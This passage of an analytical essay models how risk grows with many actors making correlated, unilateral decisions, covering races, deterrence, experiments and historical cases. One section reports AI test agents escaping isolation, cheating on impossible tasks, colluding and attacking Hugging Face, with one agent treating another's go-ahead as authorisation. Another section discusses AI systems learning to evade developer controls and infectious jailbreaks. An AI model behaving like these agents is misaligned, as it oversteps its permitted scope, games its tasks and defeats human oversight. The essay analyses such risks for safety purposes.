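Actors can also come to share causes of failure through sensible individual choices. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than varied, noisier judgements, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes.

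### When everyone makes the same misjudgement

Well-meaning actors' errors of judgement can also have a common source, such as one climate model that all twenty nations rely on. The table below adds shared errors to Bostrom and colleagues' model and gives the chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step whose true value, V*, is −1.

| Number of actors | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
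|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65% | 15.9% |

When all actors make identical errors, the number of actors doesn't affect the risk. Either all twenty nations judge the aerosols beneficial or none does, so the group makes the mistake exactly as often as one nation would. But even when half of the variance in their errors is shared, adding actors still raises the risk considerably.

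When all the actors make identical errors, the curse disappears, but no one's judgment improves. A good step with V* = +1 is now missed 15.9% of the time, whereas five independent actors would almost never miss it. A majority vote doesn't help, because it is also wrong 15.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% when errors are independent. If AI developers all asked the same AI system whether a release was safe, their errors would become more alike, as in the right-hand column, and they would lose much of the benefit of consulting one another.

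### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for some hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly took part.

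A model that treats the agents as independent can reproduce that figure only by giving each agent a 90% chance of joining, which leaves unexplained why the chance was so high for all of them. The published reports describe several common causes. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model. They also had similar difficulties. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many started looking for ways to cheat.

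Besides these shared causes, the agents influenced one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. But some agents called the attack unethical and refused to participate.

The 90% figure does not apply to AI agents in general, or even to all the agents in this test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total, and the agents that contacted one another were mostly those stuck on impossible tasks. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and warns that these agents were often unreliable. One incident at one company isn't enough to estimate p, but it does show that the number of independent chances created by 1,200 copies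 can be much closer to a handful than to 1,200.

When copies of a model share a cause of failure, whoever controls that cause can lower the risk from every copy that receives the same change. No one can do this for a thousand unrelated people. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than a hundred in some comparisons.

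### When the first failure stops the rest

The formula also goes wrong when one attempt changes the chances of later ones. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They call 1 − (1 − p)^n a "naive" model of the risk from n systems, partly because a developer may notice a failed attempt and react, following what they call a response policy. In their main example, which is deliberately extreme, the developer reacts to one clear and competent attempt by withdrawing all its AI systems until it gets new approval for its safety argument.

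Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the developer catches it. With probability 1 − s − d the attempt fails unnoticed and another can follow. The first attempt adds s to the risk, the second adds (1 − s − d)s, the third adds (1 − s − d)²s, and so on. However many attempts there are, the total cannot exceed

s/(s + d).

If s is 5% and d is 45%, the limit is 10%.

| Possible attempts | Risk if nobody reacts | Risk if the first catch stops everyone |
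|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10.0% |

Extra attempts soon add little to the risk, because the developer has probably caught one already. The 10% is also conditional on at least one competent attempt, so Clymer and colleagues multiply it by the probability of one. If that probability were 20%, the overall risk would be 2%. To estimate s and d, they propose that testers build realistic trial tasks and record how often the AI systems succeed and how often the developer catches them, assuming the systems follow the best strategies available to them.

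Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that attempts may not be independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed can learn about the controls. Suppose that after one unnoticed failure s rises to 15% and d falls to 35%. The first attempt contributes 5%. Half the time there is a second attempt, and the limit from then on is 15/50, or 30%, which adds another 15%. The total is 20%, twice the original limit. To allow for this learning, they suggest giving the AI systems a generous number of practice attempts before measuring their chance of success.

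Stopping also takes time. If twenty AI systems make their attempts at the same moment, the developer can't react to the first before the other nineteen have finished, and if the attempts are otherwise independent, the risk is back at 64.2%. A common cause, such as a signal that many copies receive together, could produce simultaneous attempts. The same dependence that reduces the number of separate chances can therefore also keep the developer from responding in time.

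The limit depends on what the developer does after catching a problem, and the Hugging Face incident is a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's chronology, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led them to take the affected system offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

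So d has to mean the chance that the developer both catches an attempt and stops the others. In the example above, if only one catch in nine led to a stop, the effective d would be 5% and the limit would rise from 10% to 50%. Risk also accumulates if the developer resumes after each catch without fixing anything. Each round carries a new 10% risk, so the total over ten rounds is about 65%.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after improving the monitoring with the incident in mind.

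None of this is possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw their copies. If the police catch one user, the others can keep trying. The 10% limit then applies to each determined user separately, so twenty independent users who each keep trying until they succeed or are caught produce a risk of up to 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, that at least one succeeds. A publicised failure might still deter some users or prompt defenders to close the gap, but these reactions are slower and less certain than switching off a service.

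### When one attempt encourages another

Publicity can also encourage attempts, because people who hear of one may copy it. If the first act causes the disaster, imitators add to the damage but do not change the probability of at least one disaster. That probability does rise if people imitate failed attempts.

Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and that each failure inspires a Poisson-distributed number of further attempts, averaging 0.5. One initial attempt then creates about a 9% risk of eventual success. If the average is 0.9, the risk is about 22%. A response policy has to take effect before imitators act, and they may hear of a failure before any safeguard is in place.

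AI systems could imitate one another much faster than people do. Clymer and colleagues discuss research on infectious jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI system ignore its restrictions and pass the input on to other systems, so that the number affected can in principle grow exponentially. They suggest that developers could restrict and monitor communication between systems, quarantine those that misbehave, and make sure that different systems don't share the same weaknesses, so that an input that works on one will probably fail on the next. But quarantine helps little if affected systems behave normally for a long time before misbehaving.

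## When the number of actors changes how each behaves

Actors respond to each other's presence as well as to each other's failures. A company with four rivals may test its AI systems less thoroughly than it would with one, and a government may hold back from an attack because the target could retaliate. The risk per actor, p, then depends on the number of actors, N, so raising N in 1 − (1 − p)^N while holding p fixed gives the wrong answer.

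### Who can cause the disaster

The effect of an extra competitor depends on whether every competitor can cause the disaster or only the winner can. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which improves their chance of winning. They solve the model under both assumptions.

Suppose five developers each carry a 2% risk of causing a disaster. If each can cause it independently, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If only the winner can cause it, the probability is 2%, and it would still be 2% with fifty developers who behaved the same way.

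In the winner-only case, the overall risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning. If one of the five carries a 10% risk and all are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 3.6%. If that developer's carelessness makes it faster, so that it wins half the time, the overall risk rises to 6%. When every developer can cause the disaster, the overall risk is 17%, regardless of how fast the careless developer is.

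The winner-only case applies to AI only if the first successful system ends the race and systems still in development cannot do the damage. The Hugging Face attack is a small counterexample to the second condition, since the agents were mostly copies of an internal research model. The risk also moves back towards 9.6% if the losers go on to finish their own systems.

The distinction affects which developer a government should help. Jensen and colleagues consider giving one of two developers cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer who thinks safety is hard to achieve, provided the other thinks it is far easier. This rule fails when both can cause a disaster, presumably because the careless developer remains dangerous even when it is losing. Under either assumption, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely,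 because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend on safety. These results come from solving the model numerically for two developers who cannot leave the race.

### Why a race can lower safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build AI in which only the winner can cause a disaster, but the number of teams can affect how careful each one is. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when μ is small, but seldom when μ is large.

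A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/N. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/N, so each team chooses

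s = μ/(eN),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. As N rises, each team becomes less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

When e and μ both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The risk rises with N much as the at-least-one probability does, but here it rises because the teams behave differently when there are more of them. Only one team can cause the disaster, so the risk would have stayed at 50% if the teams' conduct had not changed.

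What the teams know also matters. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas, with e at 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners only if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with five teams than with two.

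Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is safest in every case. This may not be a general rule. According to Jensen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that making capabilities public reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Neither result is a strong enough basis for deciding whether AI companies should publish their progress.

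The race model describes AI developers only if precautions slow them down and coming first is worth much more than coming second. Precautions may not slow them down where customers insist on safety, since few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often. The model is also better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, because μ has no obvious measurable counterpart at an AI company.

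### When others' failures undo one's own precautions

An actor can neglect safety even without a race. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, consider airlines deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening removes the danger from an airline's own bags but not from bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane in London via Frankfurt.

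In their example with two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because one time in ten a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to screen or for neither to. Each pays 185 in the first case and loses an expected 280 in the second.

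The effect of more actors depends on how harm spreads. A bag goes to only one airline, so if nobody else screens, screening is worth 181 to an airline when there are ten airlines, almost the same as when there are two. A computer virus can spread from one machine to all the others. If each unprotected computer has a 10% chance of infecting the rest, the other numbers stay the same and nobody else has protection, then protection is worth 180 to an owner in a network of two computers, 131 in a network of five, 77 in a network of ten and about 1 in a network of fifty.

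Suppose that protection costs 100 and there are ten computers. If nobody has protection, nobody has a reason to buy it, and the chance that at least one computer catches a virus from outside is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If everybody has it, nobody has a reason to give it up, and that chance is zero. The owners and costs are the same in both cases, so information about them can't determine p. Once three owners have protection, it is worthwhile for each of the other seven. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give conditions for this kind of tipping when the actors differ.

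People can become less careful when their neighbours are careful. If people can catch a disease only from each other and a vaccine works perfectly, someone surrounded by vaccinated people has no reason to get vaccinated. So some people will go without, and the rest will get vaccinated because the unvaccinated are a danger to them.

The airline and computer models apply to AI only if one developer's failure can ruin even a careful developer and further failures add little to the damage. An AI catastrophe that killed most people would meet both conditions, so a developer that expects its rivals to fail has less reason to spend on safety. But lawsuits and lost customers mainly hurt the company that failed, which gives each developer a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

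### Whether more holders bring restraint

Some writers on nuclear strategy have argued that more actors can make a disaster less likely. In a 1981 paper on nuclear proliferation, the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito distinguished deliberate nuclear war from accidental war. The only state with nuclear weapons can attack without fearing a nuclear reply. Additional nuclear states can reduce the chance of a deliberate attack, because an attacker has to consider who might retaliate. But each new nuclear state also has its own weapons, officers and warning systems that could fail, which raises the chance of an accident. Whether one more nuclear state makes war more or less likely overall depends on which effect is larger.

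An example with invented numbers shows how adding nuclear states can first lower the risk of war and then raise it. Suppose the yearly chance of deliberate war is 2% divided by the square of the number of nuclear states, and each state has a 0.1% yearly chance of starting a war by accident. The total risk is 2.1% with one nuclear state, 0.5% with three and 1.0% with ten. If accidents are ten times as likely, the total is lowest with two states, at 2.5%, and reaches 9.6% with ten.

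The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, also writing in 1981, argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might be better than no spread. He thought deterrence was easy, because no likely gain from an attack would justify even a small chance of losing several cities. A modest arsenal would therefore make both its owner and its owner's enemies cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations control the weapons and have their own habits and interests. They may favour striking before a rival is ready, fail to build forces that would survive a first strike, or run their arsenals in ways that invite accidents. The formula treats each actor as a single unit, and Sagan's objection is largely that a nuclear state doesn't behave like one. Both views are consistent with the absence of nuclear war since 1945, which could be due to deterrence or luck.

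Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and still hit back, and the attacker has something to lose. Governments considering AI-assisted attacks on each other might meet these conditions. An anonymous person with an engineered virus does not, and neither do members of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would accept their own destruction. The threat of retaliation also can't deter a developer from losing control of an AI system, since no developer chooses to. A thousand more users of an open-weight model would therefore add a thousand chances of misuse or accident without making one another more cautious. With AI, the argument for restraint applies at most to a small number of states and perhaps a few large companies.

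### When the number of actors responds

N can change as actors respond to one another. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model how AI might lead more states to seek nuclear weapons in secret, comparing technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme with those that help others detect it. They assume that about ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which makes one attempt every twenty years on average. If concealment gets far enough ahead of detection, the rate rises to as much as four times that.

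The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected over ten years. They calculate it as 1 − e^(−R), where R is the expected number of undetected attempts.

| Time for concealment technology to double | Attempt rate stays constant | Attempt rate responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 16% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% |

In the slowest case, concealment never gets far enough ahead for anyone to be tempted. In the fastest case, most of the increase comes from extra attempts, so a forecast that assumed a fixed number of attempts would miss more than half the danger.

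Allison and Herzog attribute the extra attempts partly to states' fear, when detection is poor, that their rivals may be building a bomb. But their model leaves out regional rivalries, as they acknowledge. The attempt rate depends only on the gap between the technologies, so one state's decision doesn't make another's more likely. If rivalry worked as they suggest, each entrant would make further entry more likely. For example, if every two entrants drew in one more on average, ten initial entrants would eventually become twenty. The results are also sensitive to the fourfold limit, which they chose because it seemed plausible, without a historical precedent for it.

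This kind of entry could happen in AI if some governments or companies could build a dangerous system but have chosen not to, and would change their minds if they suspected others were building one. Secrecy would then carry the risk that fear of unseen rivals leads more teams to join. The race model leaves out this risk because its number of teams is fixed, and it finds that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Fear matters less if entrants join mainly for profit, or if those who are afraid can't get the chips and staff they would need.

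### When self-interest favours a pause

The race model limits how bad a disaster can be, because it values a disaster at 0, the same as a rival's success when enmity is highest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a state would benefit from pausing its own work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields.

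Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that pauses and wins never does. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If σ is 0.1, racing raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

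Suppose that the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is therefore better when C is above 1.6, that is, when a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only when C is above 8.9. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for equal states:

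| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each state does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust, as it does for the two airlines. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does.

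When two states differ in ability, one may pause while the other races. If σ is 0.1 and the winner takes everything, a state with a 90% chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did once C exceeded about 1, but the weaker state would keep racing until C reached 3.7. A pause should also be harder with more states, as Roussel and colleagues expect, though they model only two. If the same rule for winning applied to more states of equal ability, each would pause alongside the others only when C exceeded 3.1 with five states or 3.7 with ten, compared with 1.6 with two. Each of ten equal states has only a 10% chance of winning if everyone pauses, so it has more to gain from racing while the others pause than either of two equal states would.

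A pause in this model may also be more attractive than a real moratorium, because if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, with no risk. If a pause instead meant that nobody built it, and a state valued that outcome no more highly than losing, it would join its rival in pausing only when C was above 5.7.

Many people would rate the harm of human extinction far above any of these thresholds, but the model depends on governments doing so and believing in the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a 2023 summit and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't measure C against the value of winning. The paper also cites the American executive order of October 2023 on AI safety, which President Trump revoked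 in January 2025. It has not undergone peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, which makes racing look better. The risk is 15% if both states race, and it falls only to 12% if one pauses, because the other will probably win. A state that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning and gains little safety. If each racing state could cause a catastrophe whether or not it won, the risk would be 28% with two racing and 15% with one. When the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, a state would then pause against a racing rival once C exceeded 1.6, rather than 8.9 under the original assumption. So governments that believed the loser could also cause a catastrophe would estimate a higher risk from the race but would also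 have a stronger reason to leave it.

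## Experiments and cases of people acting alone

A well-meaning actor who reasoned correctly would grow more cautious as more people gained the power to take the same step, so the risk per actor, p, would fall as the number of actors, N, rose. If real people don't make this adjustment, a formula that holds p fixed may describe them fairly well. A few experiments have tested directly whether people adjust, and much older research has tested a similar question in auctions.

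### Eight experiments on unilateral decisions

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Participants faced situations in which everyone had the same goal but different information about whether an action would serve it, and any one person could impose the action on everyone else. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while laypeople played economic games.

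The participants often imposed a step when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also sometimes declined a step that looked good, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome.

The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed too often, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Fear of blame reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

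The fifth experiment was a game simple enough to analyse exactly. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A by default, but must open B if even one member chooses it. Each member privately receives a clue pointing to one box, along with the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the clue is right. Before seeing their clue, each member sets the lowest probability at which they would act on a clue pointing to B.

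The best bar depends on what the silence of the others implies. Suppose that all N members use the same bar t and that the clues' probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A member stays silent with probability t² if B is the right box, and t(2 − t) if A is. Someone whose clue favours B with probability exactly t has odds of t/(1 − t) that B is right, and each silent companion multiplies those odds by t/(2 − t). At the best bar, the odds come out even:

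t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N − 1) = 1.

The game's solution is a bar of 74% for a group of three and 98% for a group of a hundred. In *Unilateralist*, a 2025 simulation of this game, Baldava fits a line to real players' choices. On that line, the average bar rises only from about 76% in a group of three to about 78% in a group of a hundred. The table shows how often a group would open the right box if all its members used the same bar.

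| People in the group | Players' average bar | Best bar | Right box, players' bar | Right box, best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| 100 | 78% | 98% | 50% | 97% |

One person deciding alone would be right 75% of the time. Ten people using the players' threshold for choosing B would do hardly better, and a hundred would do no better than a coin toss, because somebody nearly always chooses B whichever box is right. The group has far more information than any one member, but it goes unused because a single choice of B decides the outcome.

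In the same figures, the chance p that a given player wrongly chooses B when A is the right box falls only from 5.9% in a group of three to 4.7% in a group of a hundred. If players used the best bar, p would fall from 6.7% to 0.04%. Assuming that p stays fixed as N grows is therefore nearly right for these players, but it would be badly wrong for players who reasoned as *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* recommends. The players did show some caution, since a player who trusted every clue better than a coin toss would wrongly choose B 25% of the time.

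Higher stakes made a small difference. In Baldava's fit, raising the reward from one cent to one dollar lifts the average bar by 4.4 percentage points, though the best bar doesn't depend on the reward. Groups of three or four then become slightly too cautious, groups of five or more are still too ready to act, and a group of a hundred wrongly opens B 95% of the time instead of 99%. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' finding that fear of blame helps mainly in small groups. But the fit is Baldava's own, and the middle row of the table depends on the straight line he drew between small and large groups. The simulated players' bars also vary widely around the average, which makes matters somewhat worse in small groups because the member with the lowest bar is the most likely to act.

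### How far the fear of blame can be trusted

Other research supports the idea that sharing responsibility makes people less careful. In experiments by Reuben and co-authors, people sent more antisocial messages and felt less guilt when they decided with a partner. The effect appeared only if the partner actively took part in the decision. Perhaps the fear of blame fades in larger groups because each member expects somebody else to act too and share the blame, but this is a guess about Lewis and colleagues' results.

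Having the decisive vote can make people more likely to act. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, examined court cases in Louisiana and found a sharp break in how jurors voted at the point where one more vote would turn a failure to decide into a conviction. In their experiments too, people whose vote could tip the group into punishing someone were more likely to vote for punishment, apparently to avoid ending without a decision. In a unilateralist situation, doing nothing is usually a respectable default, but an actor who sees inaction as a failure may feel the same pull towards acting. This might happen with geoengineering during a severe heatwave.

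Findings on risk-taking for other people are also mixed. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* cites some studies in which people took fewer risks for others than for themselves, and others in which they took more. Designers of safety rules would be unwise to rely on fear of blame to offset over-optimism.

The experiments on unilateral decisions also need independent replication, and none seems to have appeared. Lewis's CV (2025) still listed *It Only Takes One* as a working paper in March of that year. The scenario studies record what policymakers and doctors say about an imagined case, which may differ from what they would do with their careers at stake. The games involve real choices, but the stakes are at most a dollar in Baldava's version. The players also know the exact odds, whereas people considering an aerosol programme are not told how likely their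 evidence is to be right.

There appears to be no comparable test with AI agents, and the human results may not carry over to them. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes language models that played a set of dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of splitting money with a passive recipient. In one game, the player could keep 600 and give 400, or keep 300 and give 700. People's choices across the games were fairly balanced, while a model without special instructions picked the option labelled "Right" in nearly every game. These games don't directly test the curse, because the dictator knows exactly what each option does. But the difference is a reason to run the box game on AI agents before assuming that they set their bar for acting as people do.

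### What bidders learn

Decades of experiments on the winner's curse offer more evidence. If each bidder's error is equally likely to be anything from −$10 to +$10, the highest of three estimates is $5 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $7.50 too high. A careful bidder therefore subtracts more from their estimate when there are more rivals.

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, put experienced bidders in groups of different sizes. In groups of three or four, people bid close to what the theory of rational bidding predicts. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost money. The bidders had learned to think about their rivals' strategy, but not about what winning implied for the object's value. A rule of thumb that suited small groups would explain this pattern, which resembles the box game, where the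 players' threshold happened to be about right for three people.

More rivals can also be a good reason to bid higher, since a low bid is less likely to win. *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior* (Kagel, Levin and Harstad, 1995) largely removed this complication by using auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding less doesn't lower the price the winner pays. In these auctions, more rivals mainly make winning a stronger sign that the bidder has overestimated the item's value. A rational bidder should therefore bid less as rivals are added, but the bidders in the experiments did not.

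Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that winning bidders consistently lost money in the early rounds. Average profits later became positive, partly because bidders had gained experience and partly because the worst of them had gone bankrupt. Profits stayed far below what rational bidding would have earned, because a sizable minority of bids still exceeded the object's expected value to a bidder whose estimate was the highest.

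Neither form of correction is likely to work well for a dangerous technology. A researcher who wrongly releases a pathogen's design may not see the consequences for years, if ever, and doesn't go bankrupt because of the mistake. If the harm is a global catastrophe, there is no chance to learn from it and do better next time.

Professionals with their own money at risk may do better. Hong and colleagues studied bids for contracts from the State of New Jersey and found that, for a large subset of the auctions, the median cost to the state rose as competition increased. More competition normally lowers prices, so this suggests that firms allowed for the winner's curse by bidding more cautiously. Such firms bid often and learn what each job cost, while a government agency or AI company facing a decision for the first time has had no such practice or feedback.

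People have also claimed to find the winner's curse in real sales of oil leases, book rights, baseball contracts, companies and property, but Kagel notes that the data are seldom reliable enough to support the claim. Oil companies might have had a motive to complain of the curse, since telling rivals that everyone overbids could encourage them to bid less. Historical cases of the unilateralist's curse are hard to interpret for similar reasons, and they usually have no prices to check.

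### The hydrogen bomb article

Although the 1979 article in the *Progressive* is well documented, it is difficult to say how many actors could have published the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of governments that held it at about four, though five had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1968. Thousands of people in those governments' weapons programmes presumably knew parts of it. The article's writer, Howard Morland, was outside these groups and assembled the design from unclassified material and interviews. The count should therefore include every outsider patient enough to do the same, and no government could have known how many there were.

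The staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get hydrogen bombs, but judged that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk. The American government obtained a court order against publication in March 1979, then abandoned the case in September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. Blocking one publisher had not kept the information secret, but the letter's author had been following the case, so the second disclosure was not independent of the first, and the attempt at suppression may have helped to cause it.

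Nobody knows whether publication did more harm than good. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal of bombs, which were simpler than hydrogen bombs, around 1990. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998. No public evidence shows that the article helped, but such help would be hard to detect. The supposed benefit, better public scrutiny of nuclear policy, is at least as hard to measure.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's change of mind in 1939 comes closer to showing the kind of error that the model describes. That year, he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off the British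 bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. By his own later judgement, both mistakes had made disclosure look better than it was. It is unclear whether disclosure was harmful, since other physicists had similar results and the bomb might have arrived at about the same time without him.

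### Horsepox

In January 2018, a Canadian team led by David Evans published a paper describing how it had assembled horsepox virus from pieces of manufactured DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. The team and the company that funded it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that publication would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Lewis and colleagues open with this case because one team decided for everyone that the work would be published, even though other researchers might have withheld it for biosecurity reasons.

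Several laboratories probably had the skills, but there is no record of which teams considered the project and declined it because of the danger. Some may have lacked the money or the interest. The company also hoped for a product, whereas the model assumes that actors want only the common good. The case contains at least two unilateral steps, building the virus and publishing the method. Publication needs a willing journal, but authors can submit to many journals in turn, so the least worried editor can decide for all of them.

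No one is known to have used the work to cause harm, but that is weak evidence about whether publication was a mistake. If publication had added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a smallpox attack, there would still be a 99.2% chance that the added risk had caused no attack in eight years, even though the expected loss could be very large.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Restraint can also hold, as it did among American microbiologists in the 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried about spreading antibiotic resistance or giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses. The pause covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and other work with the technique continued. It lasted until the Asilomar conference seven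 months later, and no laboratory is known to have broken it.

The number of laboratories able to do the work was growing quickly, but the field was still small, and most of its leading scientists knew one another. They depended on public grants and their colleagues' goodwill. The letter asked for a delay of months, with a conference to follow, so a scientist who thought the fears exaggerated lost little by waiting. Each of these conditions makes a principle of conformity easier to follow, and few of them hold for an anonymous group scattered across many countries.

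It is less clear that the moratorium prevented a disaster. Biologists later did many of the experiments safely, and the American authorities relaxed their rules within a few years. The fears may have been largely mistaken, and if so, someone who ignored the letter would probably have done no harm. The case is good evidence that a group of capable people can hold back together, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened if they hadn't.

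### The cases that leave no trace

Historians hear far more often about people who acted than about occasions when nobody did. If Rotblat had kept his first resolution, his private restraint would probably not appear in any list of cases. The 1974 moratorium is on record because its organisers announced it in print. Most restraint may consist of people quietly deciding not to do something, but a reader of the known cases could easily conclude that it requires a public letter and a conference.

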